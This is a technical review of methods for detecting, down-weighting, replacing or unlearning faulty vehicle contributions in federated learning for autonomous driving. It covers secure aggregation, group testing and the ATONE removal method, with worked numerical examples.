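The result in the grid environment matters most here because the defect left only one healthy robot there. FedAvg's success rate in the grid fell from 61.4% to 33.6%, while FedDIA's stayed at about 75%. FedDIA seems to have kept what the healthy robot had learned while limiting the defective robot's influence.

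Reward weighting did 9 points better with a defective robot than without one. Tun and colleagues explain why reward weighting beat FedAvg in this test, but not why it did better with a defective robot. Perhaps the defective robot's random actions led to useful exploration, in which case the simulated defect was milder than a real one.

The evidence for the difficulty bonus is also weak. In a smaller test with four healthy robots, success was 29.6% without the bonus (α = 0), 36.4% with α = 1, and 22.4% with α = 1.25. Such jumps suggest that chance strongly affected the results, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a defective robot. Improvement may well account for most of FedDIA's success.

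FedDIA also needs a measure of success that the fault doesn't corrupt. In the simulation, the reward for reaching the goal depends on the robot's true position, but a car that trains on labels has no equivalent. Suppose three cars use their loss in place of the return, with lower being better. The loss falls from 0.30 to 0.28 on an easy road, from 1.2 to 0.8 in snow, and from 2.0 to 1.0 in a car with consistently wrong labels, as its model learns the wrong answers. FedDIA would give the third car 72% of the weight. Oort has a similar weakness. Wilhelm and colleagues found that it selected noisy clients because their loss was high. Selecting for low loss also fails. *FedRG* (2026) points out that networks eventually memorize wrong labels, which then pass as clean, while difficult but correct examples keep a high loss and get discarded.

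An intermittent fault could distort FedDIA's scores even with a reliable reward. If a loose connection disturbs the evaluation before training but not the one after, the robot appears to have improved greatly in a very difficult environment, and FedDIA gives it the highest score.

*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecApp, another recent system for reinforcement learning that relies on similarity. It drops updates that differ from the majority, then keeps only those close to a central one. Zhang and colleagues wanted a stronger defence against attackers because, in their preliminary tests, one attack cut the share of simulated highway drives without a collision from 100% to between 8% and 14% with FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. But they also note that updates vary more in reinforcement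 learning than in ordinary federated learning, because vehicles learn in different and changing environments. This makes it riskier to trust the majority. SecApp's digital twins, which are simulated copies of the driving environment, may be more useful for judging an unusual vehicle. Zhang and colleagues use them to generate varied situations for training and validation, but a server could also use one to test a suspicious model in simulated snow, if the simulation is realistic enough.

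### What losing vehicles costs

*Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* gives some idea of how much detection accuracy falls when vehicles are missing. Its experiment split the driving dataset BDD100K among eight simulated vehicles, with about half of the data going to the first and less than 1% to the last. With all eight, three versions of the YOLO object detector reached a mean AP of 59.3–61.5%. The table shows the results with some vehicles missing.

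| Missing vehicles | Share of all labelled cars | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58.6% |
| 8 | 1% | 60.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 47.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 19% | 52.8% |
| 5 and 6 | 5% | 56.8% |
| 7 and 8 | 2% | 59.1% |

The researchers attribute the differences to the amount of data lost, but this can't be the whole explanation. Losing vehicles 5 and 6, which had 5% of the labelled cars, did more harm than losing vehicle 1, which had half of them. Chance may have played a part, since the researchers did not repeat their experiments, or the two kinds of test may have differed in some other way. On KITTI, the final scores with one of the four vehicles missing were 86.8–87.5%, about the same as the 87.5% that YOLOv8 reached with all four.

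It seems, then, that a fleet can often do without one vehicle when the others have similar data. These vehicles differed mainly in how much data they had. Their mix of cars, pedestrians and traffic signs was almost the same, so the others could largely make up for a missing one. If a fleet lost its only car in snow, the others could not make up for it because they would have no snow data.

The study's lighting tests are closer to that case. YOLOv8 scored 51.3% at night after training only on daytime images, compared with 54.2% after training on night images. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 42.4% and 49.8%, respectively. Excluding every vehicle that drives at night could similarly lower the model's night scores.

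Keeping the unusual vehicles may not be enough either. In snow, YOLOv8 scored 63.6% after training only on snow images but 57.9% after training on all kinds of weather, the largest gap among the five weather conditions. Only about 9% of the images with weather labels showed snow, so clear roads influence a model trained on the whole mix far more. Updates from a car in snow may therefore need more than their usual weight, which is the kind of adjustment FedDIA makes.

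### What keeping poor data costs

In *Vehicular Federated Learning for Pedestrian Detection under Adverse Image Conditions*, Fittipaldi, Avena and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector with plain FedAvg on five clients. They added artificial rain or motion blur to the images, or distorted the boxes that mark the pedestrians. They also cut each client's data to 24 images in these tests, so the fair baseline is an equally small set of undistorted images.

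| Training data | AP | Difference from small clean dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, clean | 99.8% | +2.1 |
| Small dataset, clean | 97.7% | – |
| Rain | 97.7% | 0.0 |
| Imprecise boxes | 92.2% | −5.5 |
| Motion blur | 88.2% | −9.5 |

Rain did no measurable harm, so excluding these clients would have gained nothing. Imprecise boxes and motion blur did more damage, but all five clients were affected. The loss would probably be smaller if only one in five were, though Fittipaldi and colleagues did not test this. The test images may also have been blurred, in which case part of the loss would reflect a harder test rather than a worse model. The task was also easy, with only 170 original photographs, none taken from a car.

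### Excluding, down-weighting or replacing

The table shows each group's share of the total weight in the fleet of 1,000 under three responses, assuming that the filter flags 19 of the 20 faulty vehicles and all 49 in snow.

| Response | Vehicles in snow | Faulty vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Exclude flagged vehicles | 0% | 0.1% |
| Reduce their weight to 0.3 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
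| Replace them, with snow vehicles in reserve | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Replace them, without snow vehicles in reserve | 0% | 0.1% |

Reducing the weight of a suspect update makes a mistake less harmful, but it doesn't help the server distinguish snow from faults, because it cuts the influence of both by roughly two thirds. The choice between reducing the weight and excluding the update should therefore depend on how much harm the suspected fault could do. A car with slightly imprecise labels may still be worth keeping at a lower weight, as in the FedNS tests, where reducing noisy clients' weight worked much better than removing them. If an update could ruin the model even at 30% of its normal weight, the server should leave it out until someone has checked the car.

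In *FairEquityFL*, Islam et al. (2025) temporarily suspend vehicles whose accuracy or loss crosses a threshold, accepting that this gives vehicles unequal chances to take part. In their simulation, the system found the vehicles that had crossed the threshold, but this doesn't show that those vehicles were faulty. Making the suspension temporary also helps a car driving in snow only if the snow has melted by the next check. *RAB2-DEF* instead uses explanations of the models' behaviour to avoid penalizing honest clients with poor data.

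Replacement gives the best results in the table, but only if the server can find a suitable substitute. *Enhancing robustness in federated learning using minimal repair and dynamic adaptation* (Sousa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECS-HDSR, a method for handling vehicles that fail during training. The server gives priority to vehicles with a varied mix of classes and keeps others in reserve. When a vehicle fails, the server replaces it with a similar one from the reserve, measuring similarity with the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other.

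The measure of variety is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of a vehicle's examples that belong to class c. A car that has recorded four kinds of traffic sign equally often has an entropy of 2. One that has recorded only a single, very rare kind has an entropy of 0, even if no other car has seen that sign. Random labels, on the other hand, spread a car's examples evenly over the classes and raise its entropy. Entropy can therefore favour a faulty car over one with rare data.

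In *PRINCE*, Lopes, Sousa and colleagues compared ECS-HDSR with their own newer method, which tries to predict failures before selecting vehicles. They simulated 58 vehicles learning to recognize traffic signs and selected 11 per round.

| Method | Selected vehicles that finished | Rounds to 60% accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 61.3% | 35 | 83.9% |
| Random selection | 25.2% | 106 | 72.8% |
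| ECS-HDSR | 35.7% | 48 | 71.5% |

Replacement made training much faster at first but did not improve the final model. PRINCE did better by avoiding vehicles that were likely to fail, but this could exclude a car that drives where coverage is poor. The failures in this test were lost connections, too few computing resources and aborted training, so the results are weak evidence about replacing vehicles that have bad data.

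When a healthy car loses its connection, the car with the most similar data is a good substitute. This approach can fail for a car with a defective camera, because the most similar images may come from another car with the same defect. To avoid the bias that discarding problematic clients would cause, *RCSR* replaces them with normal ones from a group with similar data. But the server must first identify which members of the group are normal, and a car that is the only one driving in snow has no group to provide a replacement.

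## Checking updates that the server cannot read

FedDebug and most other diagnostics have to read each vehicle's update, but an update can reveal what the vehicle recorded. If a vehicle trains on a single image, one training step changes an output neuron's weights by the image's features h times a factor, as in the road-surface models. The step also changes the neuron's bias, a constant added to its output, by that factor alone. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second to get h, which is the image itself in a network with only one layer.

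Real updates mix many images and many training steps, which makes reconstructing the training data much harder. According to the European Union briefing, reconstruction works only for a fraction of the data, and the risk has to be assessed case by case. But *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that recovered sensitive data from clients' gradients. For a car, such data could include the street where the driver lives.

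### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) credits Bonawitz and colleagues (2017) with the first such protocol for federated learning. In a common version, each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One vehicle adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, vehicles A and B might agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70.

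| Vehicle | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +50 + 20 | 70.9 |
| B | 1.1 | −50 + 70 | 21.1 |
| C | 9.0 | −20 − 70 | −81.0 |
| Sum | 11.0 | 0 | 11.0 |

In practice, each parameter gets its own mask, and the vehicles calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a large value, like hours on a clock. A masked number is then equally likely to be any value in the range, so the server learns nothing about the update from it.

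If C drives into a tunnel before sending, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 92.0 instead of 2.0. Vehicles therefore give one another shares of their secrets in advance. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) describes Shamir's secret sharing as a fundamental building block. In this scheme, the secret can be the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share reveals nothing about it. A and B can combine their shares of C's secret, and the server can then subtract the leftover 90.

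The masks that hide private data also hide faults. The server can't tell from the total of 11.0 whether C sent 9.0 or all three vehicles sent about 3.7. It therefore can't compute a median, run Krum or compare active neurons. It can test the new model and discard the round if the model is worse, but it then loses the updates from A and B too, and C may return in the next round.

### Fourteen rules for traffic lights

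In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) studied robustness and privacy in traffic light classification. They simulated 20 vehicles with heterogeneous data, five of which were attackers. The vehicles trained a small network with two convolutional layers for 200 rounds to classify lights from the LISA dataset as red, yellow or green.

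The study compares 14 aggregation rules under seven attacks. In one attack, the vehicles flip labels, and in another, called scaling, they train on images with a hidden trigger and enlarge their updates. The other five use harmful updates calculated to get past defences. Mia and Amini call all 14 rules secure, but the rules are meant to resist bad updates, and most were designed for updates the server can read. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the rules in per cent.

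| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Scaling | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.7 | 99.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Median | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Krum | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 84.3 |
| FLTrust | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| SignGuard | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| FLOD | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 96.3 |
| FoolsGold | 51.2 | 51.2 | 97.2 | 45.9 |

Six of the seven attacks each lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by less than two points, so the task hardly separates good defences from bad ones. Accuracy could also hide a dangerous failure, because a model could probably miss every traffic light of the rarest colour, presumably yellow, and still score 97%. The failed models repeatedly scored exactly 51.20%, 45.88% or 2.92%. These add up to 100%, so they are probably the shares of the three colours in the test set, each scored by a model that gave the same answer for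 every image.

The study does not test accidental faults such as dirty lenses, failed sensors or wrongly filled gaps. Flipped labels come closest.

Mia and Amini hid the updates with multiparty computation, which splits each number into random-looking shares (for instance, 9.0 into 4.2, −31.0 and 35.8) and gives them to separate computers. The computers calculate with the shares without seeing the original number. Mia and Amini tested this with FedAvg and with FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to an update that the server computes from its own data. With the fastest protocol, 50 rounds took 4.0 hours for FedAvg and 14.0 hours for FLTrust, which also needed 14 times as many messages. The computers can sum hidden numbers by each adding up its own shares, but they generally have to exchange messages to multiply them, as FLTrust's similarity score requires.

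### Checking before masking

The solution that takes the least computation is to let each vehicle check its own data or update before adding the mask. FedSRC, for example, needs only a quick run of the shared model on the vehicle, and the server never has to read an update. The EU briefing similarly recommends making sure that sensors and data conversion work properly at each site.

A vehicle that fails the check can stay out of the round or send a masked zero. With a masked zero, the server wouldn't learn that the vehicle had failed, which is good for privacy but makes it harder for the carmaker to arrange a repair. The vehicle could report the fault without sending its update.

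### Proving that an update is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vehicle show that a hidden number has some property without revealing the number. In RoFL, the vehicle first commits to each parameter change w by sending

c = g^w · h^r

where g and h are public and r is random. Nobody can feasibly work out w from c, and the vehicle can't later claim a different w. Multiplying the commitments of two vehicles gives

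g^(w₁ + w₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂)

which is a commitment to the sum of their changes, so the commitments fit secure aggregation. The vehicle then proves that every change lies within a range, or that the update as a whole is no longer than a limit B.

In RoFL's tests, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times, and limiting the length of updates prevented this. The limit worked less well against errors on rare inputs, such as a 7 written in the European style. Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates do little to correct the error. A car that mislabels ice would pose the same problem in a fleet that rarely encounters it.

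Armadillo adds similar proofs to a protocol that can remove a vehicle with an invalid proof and still compute the sum. With RoFL, the server has to abandon the round, so one defective car could repeatedly stop training for the whole fleet. In Ma and colleagues' tests of Armadillo, each client needed about 1 second of computing for an update with 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for one with 16,000, and sent 166 and 660 kilobytes, respectively. If computing time and data kept growing at the same rate, a client sending an update with AutoFed's 15.6 million parameters would need about 4 hours of computing per round and would send about 500 megabytes, eight times the size of the model. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and put very large ones out of scope.

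For ordinary faults, most of this overhead may be unnecessary. A car with a broken camera can still run software that shortens any update longer than B. Suppose B is 2.0 and four vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. If the fifth shortens its 9.0 to 2.0, the average is 1.2 instead of 2.6. The proof is needed only if the carmaker can't trust that software. With or without a proof, the limit also shortens a valid 3.0 from a car in snow to 2.0, and it doesn't affect a faulty update of normal length.

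### Testing overlapping groups

A server that can't read individual vehicles' updates can still check small groups of them. Group testing puts each vehicle in several groups, tests the sum of each group, and uses the pattern of failures to work out which vehicle is faulty. Suppose six vehicles, A to F, form four groups of three, with each vehicle in a different pair of groups. If D sends 9.0 and the others send 1.0, the two groups containing D sum to 11.0 and the other two sum to 3.0, which identifies D.

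| Group | Members | Average update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1.0 | pass |
| 2 | A, D, E | 3.7 | fail |
| 3 | B, D, F | 3.7 | fail |
| 4 | C, E, F | 1.0 | pass |

Only D belongs to both failed groups and to neither of the others. But if B were faulty too, group 1 would also fail, and healthy A would become a suspect because both of its groups had failed. If A and F were the faulty vehicles, all four groups would fail and the server could not narrow down the suspects.

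Overlapping groups also weaken privacy. Each group's sum combines three updates, but the server can use the sums to compute a combination of just two. If it adds the sums of groups 1 and 2 and subtracts those of groups 3 and 4, it gets twice the difference between A's update and F's.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) avoided this with groups based on error-correcting codes. It put 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four, chosen so that no combination of the groups' sums involves fewer than four clients. The server tests each group's model on 100 labelled images, clusters the groups by the results and by the main differences in the models' last layer, and treats the best-performing cluster as clean. Because a test can be wrong, the server then calculates how likely each client is to be bad. The test round needs about twice the communication of ordinary secure aggregation,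 and the researchers ran it only once per training run.

Xhemrishi and colleagues list hardware malfunction as a possible cause of bad updates, but their experiments use changed labels. In one, 5 of the 15 clients labelled the horses in CIFAR-10 as deer. The table shows results in per cent for the two versions of FedGT. One version excludes as many clients as it estimates to be bad, and the other excludes every client past a threshold.

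| Method | Horses mistaken for deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4 | 78.1 |
| Geometric median | 25.2 | 79.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6 | 79.5 |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3 | 76.5 |
| Bad clients known and removed | 3.7 | 80.5 |

The threshold version removed most of the damage, but its overall accuracy was 4 points lower than with perfect removal, probably because it also excluded healthy clients. Five bad clients are a hard case, since only about 15% of possible groups of four contain none of them. If 2% of a large fleet were faulty, about 92% of groups of four would contain no faulty vehicles.

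The harm from false exclusions was clearer on skin images, where data differed between clients. With no bad clients, the threshold version lowered accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 63.3% to 60.7%. With five, it scored 54.9%, worse than the 60.3% without a defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that FedGT flagged some healthy clients because their unusual data made the group's model perform worse on the test images.

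### Robust rules on hidden updates

The server can also apply a robust rule without reading the updates, but many of these rules take a lot of computation when run this way. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) explains that even comparing two hidden numbers is slow. An ordinary program can stop at the first digit that differs, but a private one has to process every digit, or its running time would reveal information. Computing a median requires many such comparisons. The paper's own system lets the server read the updates and proves to outsiders that the server filtered them correctly.

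The geometric median is easier because a server can approximate it with a few secure sums. In the method of Pillutla and colleagues, each vehicle calculates its distance from the current estimate z and gives itself a weight that shrinks with distance. With equal amounts of data, the next estimate is

z(new) = Σₖ (wₖ / ‖z − wₖ‖) / Σₖ (1 / ‖z − wₖ‖)

The server needs only the two sums. For the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, its first estimate is the average, 2.6, and the next two are 1.5 and 1.1. Each estimate takes one secure aggregation, so a round takes three, which triples communication. The server never learns which vehicle sent the outlier, so it can limit the damage but can't flag the vehicle for repair.

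FLTrust under multiparty computation can give a single faulty vehicle almost no weight, but it took 3.5 times as long as FedAvg in Mia and Amini's test. It also needs computers that don't share their data with each other, which Ma and colleagues point out is hard to ensure when one organization owns them all, as a carmaker might. *SLVR* (2025) tests each hidden model on validation data from other clients. In a fleet, cars that have driven in snow could help check another car's update trained on snow driving.

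### Large models and lost connections

None of these experiments used an object detector. FedGT tested the model closest in size to AutoFed, the image classifier ResNet-18, which has about 70% as many parameters. All its clients took part in every round, but a lost connection could make the results of a group test misleading. If D's update reached group 2 but not group 3, only group 2 would fail, and no single faulty vehicle would explain the result.

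Armadillo's tests did include lost connections, in a simulation where up to 10% of 1,000 clients could drop out. It finished in 37 to 55 seconds, including waiting time. An older protocol with similar guarantees took at least 203 seconds because it exchanges messages in 9 to 13 stages instead of 3, and clients can drop out at each stage. But the largest model in these tests had about a thousandth as many parameters as AutoFed's. Mia and Amini's network was also small, and they report no vehicles dropping out.

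On-board checks are the easiest to scale, since a car can run them before it agrees on any masks and without extra cryptography.

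## Removing a faulty contribution after it shows up on the road

Some faults pass every check and show up only when a car drives with the shared model. Suppose one car's software labels pedestrians in fog as road. Few of the car's images show fog, so its update is similar enough to the others to pass the filters that compare updates on arrival. Many rounds later, a different car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the driver has to step in. The near miss reveals an error in the shared model, but not which vehicle introduced it or in which round. By then, every car that has downloaded the model since the faulty update has the same error, and cars outside network coverage will keep it until they reconnect.

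In *Initiating Removal from Operational Symptoms in Federated Vehicular Networks*, Ding, Huang and Duan (2026) treat errors on the road as symptoms and use them to look for the cause among past contributions. A contribution consists of the updates that one vehicle sent during a certain period and within a certain scope, such as one object class or one stretch of road. Their method, ATONE, estimates how much of each contribution remains in the shared model and whether this remainder makes the fleet's current errors worse. If a trial confirms that it does, the server subtracts the contribution from the model.

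### Methods that must be told what to forget

Federated unlearning is the removal of a past contribution from a shared model. The safest way is to retrain the model from scratch without the contribution, which *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) calls exact unlearning. Approximate methods are faster but may leave traces. Interest in the subject comes largely from privacy laws that let people have their data erased, so the methods start from a request that names what to remove. *SCALE* (Ding, Wu and Huang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of target: everything a client contributed, its examples of one class, or individual examples.

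A recent method for vehicles comes from Chini, Margaritis and Katsaros (2026), in *CULypso*. Cars form clusters, and the head of each cluster stores its members' updates. When vehicle u asks to be forgotten, the head sends that vehicle's updates to a roadside server, which corrects the cluster's average for every past round:

Δ(corrected) = (Δ(cluster) − αᵤ · Δᵤ) / (1 − αᵤ)

Here αᵤ is the vehicle's share of the cluster's data. In the earlier example of five vehicles with an average of 2.6, removing the faulty 9.0 gives (2.6 − 0.2 · 9.0) / 0.8 = 1.0, which is the average of the other four.

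The server then replays all the rounds from the initial model, using the corrected averages. As with FedDebug, the later updates introduce an error because the vehicles calculated them from the faulty model. In the example, the healthy vehicles' second updates average −1.6, which moves the parameter from 1.0 to −0.6 in the replay. CULypso therefore ends with some rounds of normal training to correct this error.

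*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces this error by estimating how each remaining client's update would have differed if the client had started from the corrected model. The server requests real updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks too large. In a test on MNIST with 40 malicious clients, the recovered model was as good as a retrained one, and recovery took the clients 88% less work than retraining.

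FedRecover has to store every model and update. *Federated Unlearning in the Internet of Vehicles* (2024) describes a method that cuts storage by about 95% by keeping only the direction of each update. The method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) keeps only a short window of the malicious clients' updates. The one in *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li et al., 2026) needs only one round of local training per client. But all these methods require knowing which clients' contributions to remove, and a car won't request removal if its labeling errors haven't been detected.

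### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

FLForensics looks for the clients behind a mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, designed it for attacks that make a model give a chosen wrong answer for chosen inputs. During training, the server saves the shared model and all the clients' updates at regular checkpoints. If the finished model assigns an image x to the wrong class y, client i gets the score

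sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ

where wₜ is the shared model at checkpoint t, gᵢ,ₜ the client's update, αₜ the learning rate, and ∇ℓ the gradient of the loss for the image with the wrong label y. A positive score means that the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

A healthy client can also get a high score. For example, if the model misclassifies a pedestrian as road, a car that has recorded many empty roads will have made "road" more likely for every image. The server therefore calculates a second score for each client, using a random image with the label y. It flags clients as suspect if they score high for the misclassified image but comparatively low for the random one.

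With 20% malicious clients, FLForensics classified 95–100% of clients correctly in tests with three attacks and five datasets, none of them from driving. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of healthy clients. However, its checkpoints take a lot of storage. For 100 clients and a small CIFAR-10 model, 150 checkpoints took 15 gigabytes. For 1,000 vehicles and a model the size of AutoFed's, 150 checkpoints would take about 9.3 terabytes.

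FLForensics is less suited to accidental faults. It did not work against attacks that make a model less accurate overall, as a dirty camera might, and Jia and colleagues tested it only when at least 10% of clients were malicious. It also doesn't repair the model, which requires another method. In one test, retraining without the clients it had identified cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

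Ding and colleagues also object that FLForensics counts the influence a contribution had when it arrived, even if later training has erased it. ATONE is instead designed to score only the influence that remains.

### Estimating what is left

A driving model has millions of parameters, but ATONE's score considers only the few directions in which the model has recently changed. If θ[τ] is the shared model in round τ, the change in that round is

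w[τ] = θ[τ+1] − θ[τ]

The server stores the last q changes as the columns of a matrix W[τ]. It then calculates perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and stores them in a matrix V[τ]. By default q is 8, so a car can calculate V[τ] itself if it has the last nine models, though a car that has just come back into range may not have them all.

Each car also calculates the gradient of the current model's loss on its recent driving data, which shows how the errors would grow if the parameters changed. It sends the server only the gradient's q components along the directions in V. The server averages these components over the fleet, giving extra weight to reported symptoms. The result, d, is a list of eight numbers that describes the fleet's current errors.

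Unlike with FLForensics, no one has to pick out a labelled failure, but computing the loss still requires correct labels. If a car labels its own images with the shared model, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as emergency braking or another car's detections.

Next, the server estimates how fast training erases a past contribution. Where the loss curves steeply, the vehicles' training quickly pulls a displaced parameter back, so the changes in that direction shrink from round to round. ATONE calculates the rate of shrinkage as

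M[τ] = −V[τ]ᵀ · (W[τ+1] − W[τ]) · W[τ]⁺ · V[τ]

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, a form of division for matrices. In a model with two parameters, suppose that recent rounds have changed only the first one, by 0.8 and then by 0.4. V then contains just the direction of the first parameter, and M is −(0.4 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.5. Each round removes half of any displacement in that direction.

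For contribution u, let gᵤ be its weighted update and tᵤ the round of the first model that contains it. What is left of it inside the subspace in round t is

zᵤ = (I − M[t−1]) · … · (I − M[tᵤ]) · V[tᵤ]ᵀ · gᵤ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. If a faulty contribution shifted the two parameters by 4 and 3 three rounds ago, the shift in the first has shrunk to 2, then 1, then 0.5, so zᵤ is 0.5. Nothing pulls the second parameter back, so it is still off by 3. That parameter might matter only for pedestrians in fog, which the other cars' data hardly include.

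The printed formula lacks a conversion it needs because V changes from round to round. The numbers in zᵤ refer to one version of V, and the next M refers to another. Even if only the order of the directions changed, the software would apply one direction's shrinkage to another. A conversion would be easy to add.

### The score and its blind spot

The score of contribution u multiplies the evidence by what is left of the contribution, component by component, and adds up the results:

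score(u) = d · zᵤ

If raising the first parameter by 1 increases the fleet's error by 0.2, then d is 0.2 and the faulty contribution scores 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. A high score means the remainder pushes the model in a direction that makes the current errors worse. To save time, the server carries d backwards through the rounds instead of carrying every contribution forwards. A single backward pass gives the same scores for all the contributions.

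However, the score leaves out all effects outside the subspace. Suppose that raising the second parameter by 1 increases the error by 1.0. What remains of the faulty contribution then adds about 0.2 · 0.5 + 1.0 · 3 = 3.1 to the error, but the score includes only 0.1 of this. A nearly harmless contribution that shifted the parameters by 2 and 0 one round ago would score 0.2 and look more suspicious. If the gradients were the same when the faulty contribution arrived, a score based on the complete update, as in FLForensics, would be 0.2 · 4 + 1.0 · 3 = 3.8. This score would overstate the effect on the first parameter but include the effect on the second.

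This is a serious weakness, because the longer an effect survives, the more likely it is to lie outside the subspace. Ding and colleagues acknowledge the missing part and give it as their reason for holding a trial before removing a contribution. But a trial takes place only if the score is high enough, so it can't help with a faulty contribution that scores too low.

The score should work better for recent faults. The change from the round in which a contribution arrived stays among the last eight changes for eight rounds, so the subspace covers at least part of the contribution's direction during that time. A near miss 50 rounds later is a harder case and closer to the problem ATONE is meant to solve.

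### Suppressing first, subtracting later

ATONE uses the scores in two ways. In every round, it slightly suppresses all suspicious contributions as part of the normal averaging:

θ[t+1] = θ[t] + Σₖ pₖ · gₖ − Σᵤ λᵤ · V[t] · zᵤ

The first sum is the usual weighted average of the vehicles' updates gₖ, with weights pₖ. The strength λᵤ rises with the contribution's score, up to a cap meant to limit the loss of accuracy per round. In the example, with λᵤ = 0.2, the server would move the first parameter back by 0.1. Suppression can't correct the second parameter because it works only inside the subspace.

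If a contribution's score exceeds a threshold κ, the server prepares to remove it completely by subtracting

(I − V[tᵤ] · V[tᵤ]ᵀ) · gᵤ + V[t] · zᵤ

The server subtracts the part of the update outside the subspace (the first term) as the vehicle sent it, but subtracts the part inside (the second term) only to the extent that it remains in the model.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
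| Original shift | 4 | 3 |
| Left after three rounds | 0.5 | 3 |
| Subtracted by ATONE | 0.5 | 3 |
| Error if the server subtracts the original shift | −3.5 | 0 |

The server doesn't store old updates, so the vehicle that sent the faulty update has to send the server the part of it outside the subspace. The vehicle must have kept its old updates and be reachable. Otherwise, the server can correct only the first parameter.

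The two corrections can also overlap. In the round after the one in the table, training alone would reduce the first parameter's error from 0.5 to 0.25, and suppression would bring it down to 0.15. The subtraction formula doesn't account for suppression, so it would still subtract 0.25.

### The trial round and false reports

Before the server permanently subtracts the contribution, it sends the corrected model out for one round. A few vehicles report whether the error is gone and how much accuracy on normal data has changed. If the error remains or accuracy falls too far, the server keeps the contribution. A carmaker would presumably have cars run the trial model in the background, since nobody has yet shown that it is safe to drive with.

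The trial also protects against false reports. A hacked car could invent near misses to get an honest car's contribution removed. *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a related attack using malicious unlearning requests, which succeeded 80% of the time in tests with only 0.3% malicious requests. In ATONE, removing the honest contribution would fix no real error, so honest cars in the trial would report no improvement.

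This works only if most of the cars in the trial are honest. If 20% of the fleet were hacked and the server followed the majority of five randomly chosen cars, the attackers would control about 6% of trials. Suppression lacks this protection, because an invented symptom enters the evidence with extra weight and the server can start suppressing an honest contribution without any trial. Ding and colleagues report no tests with invented symptoms.

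Cars on clear roads can't be used to check whether removing a contribution makes the model worse in snow, so the server should include cars that drive in conditions similar to the suspected car's, if there are any.

A trial that removes one car's contribution could miss a fault that many cars share. If 20 cars have all labelled pedestrians in fog as road, removing one car's contribution may not fix the error, so the server would wrongly treat that contribution as sound. The server could avoid this by testing the removal of all 20 contributions together, for instance by grouping cars with the same software version.

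### Suspending a vehicle for one scope

After a confirmed removal, the server suspends the vehicle only for the affected scope, whereas FedTrident and FedDebug exclude the whole vehicle. If 100 of a car's 2,000 images show pedestrians in fog, and the server suspends the car for that scope, the fleet would lose 5% of the car's data instead of all of it. A mistaken suspension would also do much less harm, especially if the car's other data are rare.

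To do this, the server has to identify which part of an update belongs to which scope, and Ding and colleagues don't explain how. A neural network's update mixes the effects of all the training images. The car could leave out the affected images when it trains, or train on each scope separately and send several updates, which would take more bandwidth.

The scope of the exclusion also has to match the cause of the fault. Excluding only a car's contribution on pedestrians in fog makes sense if its labelling software fails only there. If the cause is a camera that has slipped out of position, the car's images of cyclists and traffic lights are faulty too, and the server would continue to use updates trained on them. ATONE also has no stated rule for ending a suspension.

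### When the subtraction is exact

Ding and colleagues prove that, under three main assumptions, the subtraction gives exactly the model that training without the faulty contribution would have produced.

1. Each round acts like one step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere.
2. The subspace stays the same from the arrival of the contribution until its removal.
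3. The loss is flat in every direction outside the subspace, so training never changes the model there.

None of these assumptions holds exactly for a neural network. Vehicles take many local steps per round, and V changes as training continues. Assuming constant curvature also ignores the possibility that an early contribution affects everything the model learns later. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) stresses that contributions during critical periods of training can have disproportionate and lasting effects.

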